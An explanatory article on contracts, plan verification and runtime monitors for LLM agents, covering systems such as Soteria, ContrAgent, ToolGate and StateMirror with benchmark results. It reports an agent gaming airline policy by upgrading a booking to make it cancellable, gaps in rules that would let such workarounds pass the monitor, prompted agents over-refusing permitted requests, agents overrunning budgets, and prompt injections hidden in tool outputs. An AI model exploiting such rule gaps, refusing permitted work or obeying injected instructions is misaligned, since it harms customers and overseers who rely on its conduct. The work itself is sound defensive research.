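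Another language model could review the plan with much less preparation, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, cites evidence that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise its own work. The survey also describes a limit of static analysis, which works on finite workflows fixed in advance but cannot verify plans that an agent makes up as results arrive. Soteria partly gets around this limit by including the possible branches in the plan and writing a new plan at each turn of a conversation. However, it rejects loops, so a plan to keep querying the payment service until a refund appears would have to spell out a fixed number of attempts.

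A proof also covers only the values that the plan has read. The agency still needs to check the fee while the plan runs, in case the airline has raised it since.

### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in online retail, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and similar tools. They used four models and compared it with four baselines. One was an agent with the policy in its instructions but no guardrail. The other three were NeMo Guardrails, which has a model judge each proposed call; AgentSpec, which tests calls against programmed rules; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks contracts during execution.

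A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best baseline for each combination on the left and Soteria on the right.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
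| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria also had 100% conformance throughout, meaning that no task contained a rule violation. The best any baseline managed was 93%.

The large gain for Opus in retail came mostly from getting it to make the required changes. Without guardrails, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it often gathered all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a person. With a plan that named the call and its arguments, it made the change every time.

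The 100% figure shows that Soteria's monitor works, but it can't show that the rules capture the policy. The experiment scored conformance against the same kind of rules that the monitor enforces during execution. Formalising the policies took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found and corrected rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out.

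The published airline rules still seem to have gaps. The policy offers compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still count as conformant.

Another gap is that any lookup showing business class before the cancellation satisfies the eligibility rule. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it cancellable, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues regard this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The monitor would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether the passenger had flown. But an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then checked the flown status would apparently pass.

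Soteria's lead on Toolathlon also depends largely on counting rule violations. When violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku completed 16.3% and 9.3%. Many of the Toolathlon rules concern working habits, such as listing a directory before writing a file and reading the file back afterwards. An agent can skip these steps and still produce the right file. Whether the rules justify the lost completions depends on how much damage they prevent. The airline and retail tasks showed no such tradeoff, because no baseline completed more of them than Soteria even when violations were ignored.

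### How much the check before execution contributed

To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + Verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + Sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
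| + Monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone added two percentage points of success for one model and none for the other. The monitor made a much bigger difference, probably because the executing model may depart from its plan. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a verified plan, so we can't tell from it how well the monitor would have done alone. AgentSpec is a rough substitute for that test because it enforced a translation of the same rules, and it reached 50% and 36%.

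Sub-plans, ready-made procedures that each serve as a single step, helped more with verification than with success. The proof of the larger plan relies only on each sub-plan's contract, not its internal steps. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write out every step. The median plan shrank from 11 stages to 8, and the remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to fix than policy violations.

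The main results come from one attempt at each task. In a separate test, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks but allowed only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In conversations, Soteria cost more than the unguarded agent because it had to replan at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without guardrails. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

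Checking a plan before it runs does have an advantage that the ablation doesn't measure well. A monitor can block a bad call, but it can't make the agent perform a step that is required later. If the agency requires a confirmation email after every cancellation, a proof can establish that every path through the plan includes one. A monitor might detect a missing email only when the agent stops, after the booking has been cancelled.

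*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable evidence for advance checking. It chains contracts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 workflows and their contracts, and three workflows that passed the check were compared with three that failed on each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of a set of hard programming problems, against 43.5% for the failing ones. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

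Such a check can catch a step that needs evidence the model cannot access. In one rejected workflow, the instructions required the model to verify a fix using evidence from an earlier step, but each step ran without access to the previous conversation. A person could easily miss this problem because the instructions make sense when read in order.

The comparison doesn't show that fixing the contracts would have raised the scores by that much. The workflows that failed may have been worse in other ways, and with three in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could change the gap considerably. The model-written contracts were mostly accurate. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 clauses by hand and found 36 errors. Correcting them did not change any workflow's verdict.

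### When one tool may replace another

A verified plan may have to run with a different tool from the one in the proof, because a service is down or its owner has released an update. Hoare noted in 1969 that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. In 1994, Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, gave conditions under which the replacement's contract can also differ from the original:

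old precondition ⇒ new precondition
new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

Eiffel applies this rule to subcontractors, and chaining explains why it works. The plan's proof already shows that the old precondition holds before the call, so the new one holds too. The later steps rely only on the old postcondition, which the new one implies, so nobody has to redo the proof.

*Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) illustrates a contract violation with a car brake. The original brake works at any speed, but its replacement works only below 160 km/h. Every test at city speeds would pass, but a driver who relies on the original contract could find that the brake doesn't work on a motorway.

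The postcondition rule can be slightly looser. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (2011) quotes a version in which the new postcondition has to imply the old one only for calls that met the old precondition. Suppose a new refund tool also accepts active bookings, for which it issues a voucher. Its postcondition is "a refund or a voucher", which is weaker than "a refund". But the agency's plan calls the tool only for cancelled bookings, and it still pays a refund for those, so the agency can use it.

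Liskov and Wing added a condition on how data may change over time, because other programs may share it. Their example is a set that allows insertions but no deletions, so an inserted item stays in the set. A replacement with an extra "delete" operation could obey the old contract for insertions and still break a program that relied on the item staying. Similarly, if a new payment service lets staff reverse refunds, the agency's plan can no longer assume that a booking's refund total never falls. Comparing the contracts of the two refund operations would not reveal this problem.

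Real tool updates break these rules. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) examined servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GitHub's server has a tool that creates a repository, a storage space for code. If the call leaves out the `private` setting, version 1.3 of the server creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. Both versions accept the same call, but neither guarantees the other's result. A plan checked against version 1.4 could publish confidential code if a company rolled its server back to 1.3 before the plan ran.

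An update can also break the rule by rejecting calls that the old version accepted. A newer version of Git MCP, a server for managing code, rejects an argument that an older version treated as a command option and used to create a file. The relevant part of the tool's description is the same in both versions, so comparing descriptions would not detect the change. This update was a security fix, and the agency would presumably want it even if a plan stopped working. The substitution rule is a test of whether an old proof still applies, not of whether the new tool is better.

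The rule can be too strict when applied to every possible call. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* objects that it forbids many common designs, such as replacing an unlimited queue with one that has a maximum size. But a plan needs the rule to hold only for the calls it will make. For example, a limit of 100 is harmless to a plan that never puts more than three items in a queue.

Kim and Kang took this narrower approach. Their system analyses a tool's source code to determine what a specific pending call would do under another version, and allows the switch only if the effect stays within the call's contract. They tested it on six pending calls to create a private repository. Under the new version, three of the repositories would still be private and three would be public. The system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while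 approving the new version as a whole let all six through and made three repositories public.

When the replacement is an entire agent, contracts on single calls are not enough, because a specialised version could make acceptable calls in an unacceptable order. *Concordat* (2026) compares sequences of actions instead. It removes the actions that only the specialised agent has and requires the remaining sequence to be one that the original agent allows. The specialised agent also can't reach one of the original's stages by a route that the original forbids. An agency could add a translation step to its refund agent, but not a shortcut that pays before cancelling. The specialised agent doesn't have to offer every choice that the original did, so if the original may either refund or escalate, a version that escalates every case would pass.

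### The assumption that the tools keep their contracts

All of these proofs assume that the tools' postconditions hold, and He and colleagues list this among Soteria's assumptions. If a result contradicts a postcondition during execution, Soteria stops the run because the proof no longer applies. Wang and colleagues similarly assume that a language model can satisfy each step's postcondition once the step's precondition holds, and they check this only afterwards, using the record of what happened.

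Recording a tool's version number doesn't remove the risk. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools behaved differently than they had in their first recorded responses, although every recorded version number was unchanged. A tool may pass requests to an online service, which can change without a new release of the tool.

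Experience with conventional software suggests that errors in verified systems tend to lie outside what the proof covers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. Each had a computer-checked proof, and one used Dafny. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the protocols the proofs covered, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, 3 in the verification tools, and 2 in the specifications.

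One of those bugs resembles a double refund. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the real one could deliver the same message twice, and the server applied the update both times. An old value could then overwrite a newer one. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems but many in the records of unverified ones, which is good evidence that the proofs were worthwhile. However, the connecting code was a small part of each system, while an AI plan consists largely of calls to other people's services.

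*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) draws this boundary in a design for medical workflows. A workflow can enter the shared library only with a proof that each postcondition implies the preconditions that depend on it, but the actions of external systems, AI models and people are recorded as assumptions. The proof system has not yet been evaluated, but an earlier prototype without it ran 8,728 workflows at three clinical sites over a year and completed 97.08% of them. The observed failures were in the connections to external systems, where a proof would have had to assume that the other system met its contract.

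## Checking contracts while the plan runs

A monitor can test what a proof has to assume because it has each tool's actual replies. When the plan reaches the refund step, the monitor checks the parts of that step's contract in a fixed order.

| Stage | What the monitor does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precondition | Reads the payment, the fee, the booking status and the refund total | €240, €60, "cancelled" and €0, so all four clauses hold |
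| 2. Old values | Saves the refund total | €0 |
| 3. Call | Passes the request to the payment service | The service accepts a refund of €180 |
| 4. Postcondition | Reads the refund total again and compares the two cards | 180 = 0 + 180, and the cards match |
| 5. Invariant | Tests the cap | 180 ≤ 240 |

If a clause is false in stage 1, the request never leaves the agency. A failure in stage 4 or 5 comes too late to stop the payment, but it can still stop the email telling the customer that all is well.

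The total saved in stage 2 should be the reading that the monitor used for the precondition. If the monitor read the total twice, a refund that a colleague issued between the readings would count in one clause and not in the other. With a single reading, the whole check takes seven queries, four before the payment and three after it. Comparing the numbers takes almost no time, so nearly all the time is spent waiting for other systems to respond.

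A query with side effects would change the state being tested. It would also make the plan behave differently with its checks switched off, so the agency could learn little about a run without checks from a successful test with them on. Some side effects are unavoidable, since every query adds a line to a log and may use up part of a daily allowance. A workable rule is that a query must not change anything that any clause mentions.

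Invariants need an agreed time for testing. The cap on refunds has to hold after every step. But suppose the agency also requires every cancelled booking to have either a refund or an open case with staff. This condition is true before the plan starts, false between the cancellation and the refund, and true again afterwards. A monitor that tested it after every step would reject every correct run, so the condition's author should schedule the test for the end of the plan.

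In Eiffel, an invariant may be false during a single call, when the rest of the program normally can't observe it. In a plan, it may be false between two calls, such as a cancellation and its refund, and anyone who looks at the reservation system can see the inconsistency. This may last for hours if the payment service is down, so it makes sense to put the refund directly after the cancellation.

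### Which checks to switch on

Eiffel's settings determine which clauses to check. C++26, the 2026 standard for C++, lets programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to a function and offers a choice of what a check does. *Evaluation*, a part of the standard's working draft, defines four ways of treating these conditions.

| Setting | Evaluates the clause | Calls the violation handler | Stops the program on a violation |
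|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No |
| Observe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | No | Yes |

The handler is a function that the program's owner can write, for example to record the violation. The C++ user group wrocpp recommends "observe" for adding contracts to existing code, because violations then appear in the logs and a badly written clause can't crash the program. The agency could observe a new clause such as `same_card` for a week to see how often it fails on valid refunds.

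A programmer who writes a C++ clause can't guarantee that anything will check it. The draft leaves the choice of setting to the implementation, which need not offer all four and may treat the same clause differently on different occasions. think-cell's *Trip Report* from a meeting of the C++ committee lists the ability to turn contracts off as one of two pitfalls. For a plan that moves money, it would be safer to make the setting part of the clause. The monitor, under its own configuration, would always enforce the €240 cap whatever the executor's settings, while a new clause about the wording of emails could start under "observe".

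Some committee members doubted that contracts were finished. *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, a committee paper, cites objections from national standards bodies that were still under discussion. It compares contracts to Concepts, which the committee removed from the draft of C++11 and brought back in refined form in C++20. Contracts stayed in C++26, and an April overview by InfoQ (2026) lists them among the standard's features, with all four settings.

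### Order and obligations

The refund contract describes one step, but many company rules are about the order of steps. The agency may want every refund to come after a cancellation and be followed by an email. Soteria's monitor enforces such rules alongside a plan. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, needs no plan because it checks the growing record of tool calls.

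Its contracts use temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary true-or-false conditions. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the email rule is

G(refund → F email)

or "whenever there is a refund, an email follows at some point". Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, and after each call ContrAgent gives it one of three verdicts. FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee and nothing it does later can repair that. IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee. ACTIVE covers everything else. For an agent that forgets the email, and with no assumptions to worry about, the verdicts run as follows.

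| Event | No refund before cancelling | An email after every refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the fare rules | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Agent cancels the booking | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Agent refunds €180 | ACTIVE | ACTIVE, with an email owed |
| Session ends | ACTIVE | FAIL |

After every call, ContrAgent rewrites the formula to state what remains to be done. After the refund, for instance, the email rule becomes "an email must follow, and an email must follow any further refund". ContrAgent therefore doesn't have to reread the history for each check, and the time a check takes doesn't grow with the length of the session.

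The monitor tests a proposed call before the tool runs. If it blocks the call, it also removes the call from the record, so that a refused refund doesn't create a duty to send an email. The monitor can also test a result before the agent receives it, but withholding the result doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

ContrAgent also reminds the agent of required actions, such as sending an email, because blocking calls can't make the agent take them. If a rule requires the email as the next action, ContrAgent reminds the agent and rejects anything else. If the rule only requires the email eventually, no single call can break it, so ContrAgent waits until the agent is about to finish, then lists the actions still required and prompts the agent to take them. The agent can still stop without sending the email, but unlike a proof, this method works for agents that never wrote a plan.

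#### The test on SOPBench

SOPBench is a set of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures, which permit some requests and forbid others. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo used 40 tasks from each of seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university. In the table, "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent or the guard refused. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

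| Setup | Success | Safety | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s per task |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s more |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s more |

The unguarded agent never saw the procedure, so its 32% doesn't measure disobedience. The prompted agent is the more useful comparison. It refused many requests that it should have granted, and this got worse as procedures grew longer. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules, but 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% in every group.

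A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached only 45% safety with the procedure in its prompt. With ContrAgent it reached 98%, the same as the stronger model, because the monitor's verdict depends only on the calls. But its success fell to 68%, since blocking a wrong action doesn't ensure that a weak agent then takes the right one. The stronger model also sometimes gave up when it could have continued. In the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving a message explaining the block.

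These were favourable conditions, because SOPBench supplies its procedures as trees of conditions that convert almost directly into contracts, whereas most companies have a policy written in prose. The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models. The false alarm rate was under 1% for 19 of the models, but the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and his co-authors attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, because correcting the most influential reading of the record raised the share caught by just 0.3 points. A test by an outside group would be valuable, since Xiao and Liu list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation and ContrAgent's code started from that company's open-source monitor.

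#### Rules that the record can't settle

ContrAgent gets its facts from the traffic between the agent and its tools. It can require that the agent looked up the fee before refunding, and it can search the reply for "60". If the agent never looked up the fee, ContrAgent can't do so itself.

This limit affected another test, on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in retail, airlines and telecoms. Xiao and his co-authors wrote contracts for the 37 policy rules they could check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 36% of the airline tasks, but it completed none of them four times without breaking one of these rules.

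Most of that difference comes from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in at least 97% of its successful runs. Excluding that rule raises the airline figure from 0% to 26%. A count of violations can therefore be alarming or fairly reassuring depending on whether it includes a rule that few customers would care about.

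The record of calls is more informative about some attacks. AgentDojo, another benchmark, hides an attacker's instructions in emails, search results and similar tool outputs. ContrAgent's rule blocks a call with outside effects if its target first appeared in a tool output, the user never mentioned that target, and the task doesn't need it. In recorded runs from 22 models, the rule cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The benchmark supplied the list of targets each task needs, which a real deployment would have to get elsewhere. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call that a monitor could block. For example, an attacker may only want the agent to give the user a false answer.

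### Tracked facts and fresh readings

A monitor that needs more than the list of calls can keep its own record of the world's state. *ToolGate* does this in a table of keys, values and types, with entries such as "refund total, 0, number". When a result fails the tool's postcondition, ToolGate discards the result and leaves the table unchanged.

Liu, Peng and their co-authors tested how much each half of the contract contributed. The table below gives the average success rate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tools for navigation, code repositories and financial analysis.

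| Version of ToolGate | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| No precondition checks | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| No postcondition checks | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Neither | 27.2% | 37.6% |

Postconditions mattered more than preconditions for both models. On these tasks, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% before the call and 11.8% after it. The most common reason for rejection was a made-up value, such as an invalid ID, before the call and an empty result after it. An agent that accepts an empty result may build several further steps on it, which probably explains why postconditions helped so much. Preconditions might matter more for payments, because this ranking is based on success rate, which doesn't count the damage from a call that should never have been made.

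Tracked facts are also risky for a step like the refund. Suppose the payment service pays the €180 but returns a garbled receipt. The receipt fails the postcondition, so ToolGate discards it to protect the agent's reasoning, and the table still shows a refund total of zero. If the agent tries again, the precondition 0 + 180 ≤ 240 passes and the customer gets €360 in total. A fresh query to the payment company would probably have returned 180 and blocked the second payment.

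StateMirror, a checker for agents that write software, relies on fresh readings. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) first examined 4,398 recorded runs and found that 43.9% contained at least one call that assumed something false about the workspace. Typically, the agent named a file that didn't exist or tried to import missing code. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

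StateMirror works out the preconditions from the agent's call, so nobody has to write contracts for it. If the agent proposes `python reproduce.py`, the file must exist in the current folder, and any code the script imports must be available. StateMirror checks both conditions without running the command and reports whatever is missing.

Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls that people had labelled. Its warnings were correct 94% of the time, and it found 72% of the faulty calls. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, and the slowest took almost 12 seconds. Three language models acting as judges took a median of 14 to 18 seconds and were less accurate overall. The judges were given only a condensed description of the workspace, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of being able to inspect the workspace directly.

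About three quarters of the misses occurred before StateMirror looked anything up, when it failed to work out what the call required or to reconstruct a file it needed. For instance, a command may depend on a file that isn't mentioned in its text. Written preconditions could help here, since an author who knows the tool can list requirements that aren't apparent from the call.

In a live test, Shan and colleagues took 79 tasks in which StateMirror had found a faulty call and let the agent continue from that point with blocking on. Average time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without blocking. These were 79 of 475 runs, so the average saving over all runs would be much smaller.

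When StateMirror can't determine whether a requirement holds, it allows the call and records the uncertainty. That is sensible for a coding agent, because a wrong guess usually adds a few steps. For the refund, it would mean paying €180 whenever the fare system was down. The default for an unknown verdict should be set for each tool, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Contracts that allow some violations

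Rules about tone or style are hard to keep at every step. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore divides clauses into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. The €240 cap would be hard, and "the agent writes politely" would be soft. An agent satisfies the contract if, provided that the preconditions held at the start, both of these are true:

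P(every hard clause holds at every step) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft clauses that hold falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps) ≥ p

Suppose p is 0.95, δ is 0.1 and k is 3, and there are ten soft clauses. The agent may break one soft clause at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to one. It must meet this deadline every time in at least 95% of sessions.

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies with its contract at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of no violation at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least

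1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

The agent breaks its rules just as often in both cases, but the second figure counts a repaired violation as acceptable. That is fine for a rude sentence followed by an apology. For a payment the agency can't take back, only the first figure, 37%, matters, and the remedy is to block the call.

At each step, Bhardwaj's monitor evaluates all the clauses, updates its scores and then tries to repair any soft violations, for example by prompting the model again. It records the scores before the repair, so a successful repair doesn't hide the violation. With up to 100 clauses this takes less than 10 milliseconds per step.

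The monitor found every violation in 200 scripted scenarios. These scenarios contained prepared states and no language model, so the result shows that the monitor evaluates its clauses correctly. Bhardwaj also ran 1,980 sessions with seven live models. Agents with contracts complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints, and the monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went unnoticed without it. In the main comparison, the agents with contracts also had the full rules in their prompts, while the others had none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of telling the agents the rules.

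A probability for one agent is also hard to extend to several. The original framework multiplies the agents' reliabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in 18,000 runs where one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they failed together in 90% of the runs in which either failed.

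Suppose an agency has one AI agent check another's refunds, and each gets 10% of cases wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would be wrong in about 9.5%, so the second agent would miss nearly all of the first one's mistakes. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company brought no further significant reduction.

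Without the assumption that agents fail independently, the success rate that can be guaranteed for a chain may be very low. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failures might fall on different runs, so that every run has one failure and the guaranteed success rate is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often the agents succeed together. On data from one four-stage chain, adding four such measurements to the ten they already had raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%.

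### Budgets

A contract can also limit the resources an agent uses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a company whose two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts limit tokens, tool calls, rounds of revision, money and time. Each limit is an invariant of the form "amount used ≤ budget", and the monitor tests it after every action.

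The provider reports a model call's total token count only after the call has finished, so the monitor can't stop a call midway and can only refuse the next one. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

In that experiment, three agents worked in sequence on a research task for each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule that the agents' budgets must add up to no more than the total budget. The overspending agent doesn't contradict this, because the rule covers only what the system allots to each agent, and an agent can still spend more than its allotment.

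In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 50,000-token limit itself probably caused little of this reduction, since the average with a contract was far below it. The agents with contracts also had fewer rounds, and their prompts included the remaining budget. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few runaway cases must account for much of the token use. The contract group solved five fewer problems. That difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out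 a real loss.

An agency that can't tolerate an overrun can treat the budget as it treated the cap on refunds, by turning the invariant into a precondition:

tokens used + most that the next call could use ≤ budget

Providers let the caller set a maximum length for the model's output, and the length of the input is known before the call, so the monitor can compute the left-hand side in advance. But a model may reach the maximum before finishing its answer. The postcondition then has to reject the fragment, even though the tokens have already been used.

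## Deciding who is at fault and what to do when a check fails

When a clause fails, the agency has to work out who should fix the problem and what the plan should do in the meantime. Under Meyer's rule, a failed precondition is the client's bug and a failed postcondition is the supplier's. A plan has more candidates than that. The client side consists of the planner, which wrote the steps, and the executor, which ran them. The supplier's tool works in an environment that other people can change, and the clause itself may be wrong. The refund step can fail for any of these reasons:

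| Failed clause | What the agency finds in its records | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| `fee_read` | The fee has been €90 all week, and the planner took €60 from the customer's email | Planner |
| `cancelled` | The plan includes a cancellation, but the executor never made the call | Executor |
| `cancelled` | The cancellation worked, and a colleague then reactivated the booking | Environment |
| `refunded` | The payment service reported success but never issued a refund | Tool |
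| `same_card` | The original card has expired, and the service correctly paid to its replacement | Clause |

Meyer's rule assigns blame correctly when the planner, the executor or the tool is at fault. It would wrongly assign blame to the plan when a colleague reactivates the booking, and to the payment service when a card expires. The name of the failed clause isn't enough to identify the cause either, since `cancelled` can fail for two different reasons. To tell these cases apart, the agency needs a timestamped log of every call and every reading, including the readings that passed.

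The reactivated booking resembles Meyer's example of a file that another program deletes just after a test shows it is readable. When programs run in parallel, a precondition can fail even though the client did what the contract required, and Meyer suggested that preconditions may need a different interpretation in such cases.

### The step that fails and the step that caused it

A check may fail long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the agency has no contract on its refund step. The agent records a fee of €60 when the true fee is €90, cancels the booking and refunds €180, which is €30 too much. Researchers who study failures in multi-agent systems would disagree about which step to blame. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which here is recording the wrong fee. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step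 after which every possible continuation fails. If the agency can't get the money back, that step is paying the refund, because the agent could still have reread the fare rules before then.

Both answers are useful. A developer who wants to prevent the mistake should look at how the agent recorded the fee, but catching it requires a check no later than the payment. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run can contain more than one step whose correction would have changed the outcome, so there may be several places to intervene.

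Finding the faulty step automatically is difficult. According to *DCFA*, methods that rely on a language model's own reasoning get worse as the record gets longer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) computes an error score for each step instead of generating text. On the Who&When benchmark, it located the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Naming only the right agent is a weaker result. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent and still choose the wrong step.

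### When one agent hands a tool to another

Assigning blame is harder when a program passes along a function instead of a number. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, give the example of a function g with this contract:

g : (int[> 9] → int[0, 99]) → int[0, 99]

The part in brackets describes g's input, a function that must accept whole numbers above 9 and return numbers from 0 to 99. No program can check this in general when g receives the function, since the results may depend on a file or on settings that change later. The checker has to wait until somebody calls the function, then test its input and output.

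The party that supplied the bad value is to blame. If g calls the function it was given with 0, g is at fault. If g correctly calls it with 10 and gets −10 back, whoever gave g that function is at fault. Findler and Felleisen turn this into a rule by counting how many arrows each condition is to the left of. If the number is even, g is responsible, and if it is odd, g's caller is. The condition "> 9" is to the left of two arrows, and the condition on the supplied function's result is to the left of one. For an ordinary function with a single arrow, the rule gives the same answer as Meyer's.

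Suppose the agency's plan delegates a refund to a specialist agent and gives it a currency converter. If the agent passes −180 to the converter, the agent is at fault. If it passes 180 and the converter returns a negative amount, the plan is at fault for supplying a bad converter. A monitor that looked only at who called the converter would blame the agent both times.

The problem may also appear long after the handover. In DrScheme, a programming environment, add-ons could register functions that build panels for the settings window, but a faulty function caused no error until a user opened that window. The checker therefore has to report where the contract took effect as well as where it failed. For the same reason, an agent that receives a tool should keep a record of who supplied it.

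### Whether blame leads to the bug

Contract researchers long assumed that blame helps programmers find bugs. In *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (2020), Lazarek, King and colleagues found no systematic evidence for this assumption and set out to test it in the Racket language, whose contracts follow Findler and Felleisen's design.

They illustrate the method with a program that lists prime numbers. A routine called `sift` removes the multiples of a given number, `sieve` applies `sift` repeatedly, and `primes` is the resulting list. A bug in `sift` makes the second "prime" 4. Only `primes` has a contract strict enough to detect this, so the checker blames `primes`, which only passed on what it received. The programmer finds nothing wrong there and writes a strict contract for `sieve`. The checker then blames `sieve`, and once `sift` has a strict contract too, it blames `sift`, where the bug is.

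Lazarek and colleagues applied this procedure to 228 versions of seven programs, with one bug planted in each version. They sampled 43,745 sequences of moves, and the blame reached the faulty component in all but 276. In three of the sequences that reached it, the blame first moved away from the bug by their measure of distance. The test left out bugs that even the strictest contracts didn't detect, so the results apply only once a contract has failed and don't measure how often contracts miss bugs.

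All 276 failures came from one program and involved the order of calls. In a simplified version, two routines take numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, 30, and neither may use a number above 10. The first routine should take two numbers and the second should take one. A bug makes the first routine take three, so the second gets 30 and is blamed. None of Racket's standard contracts could shift the blame to the first routine, because they can't limit how many numbers it takes.

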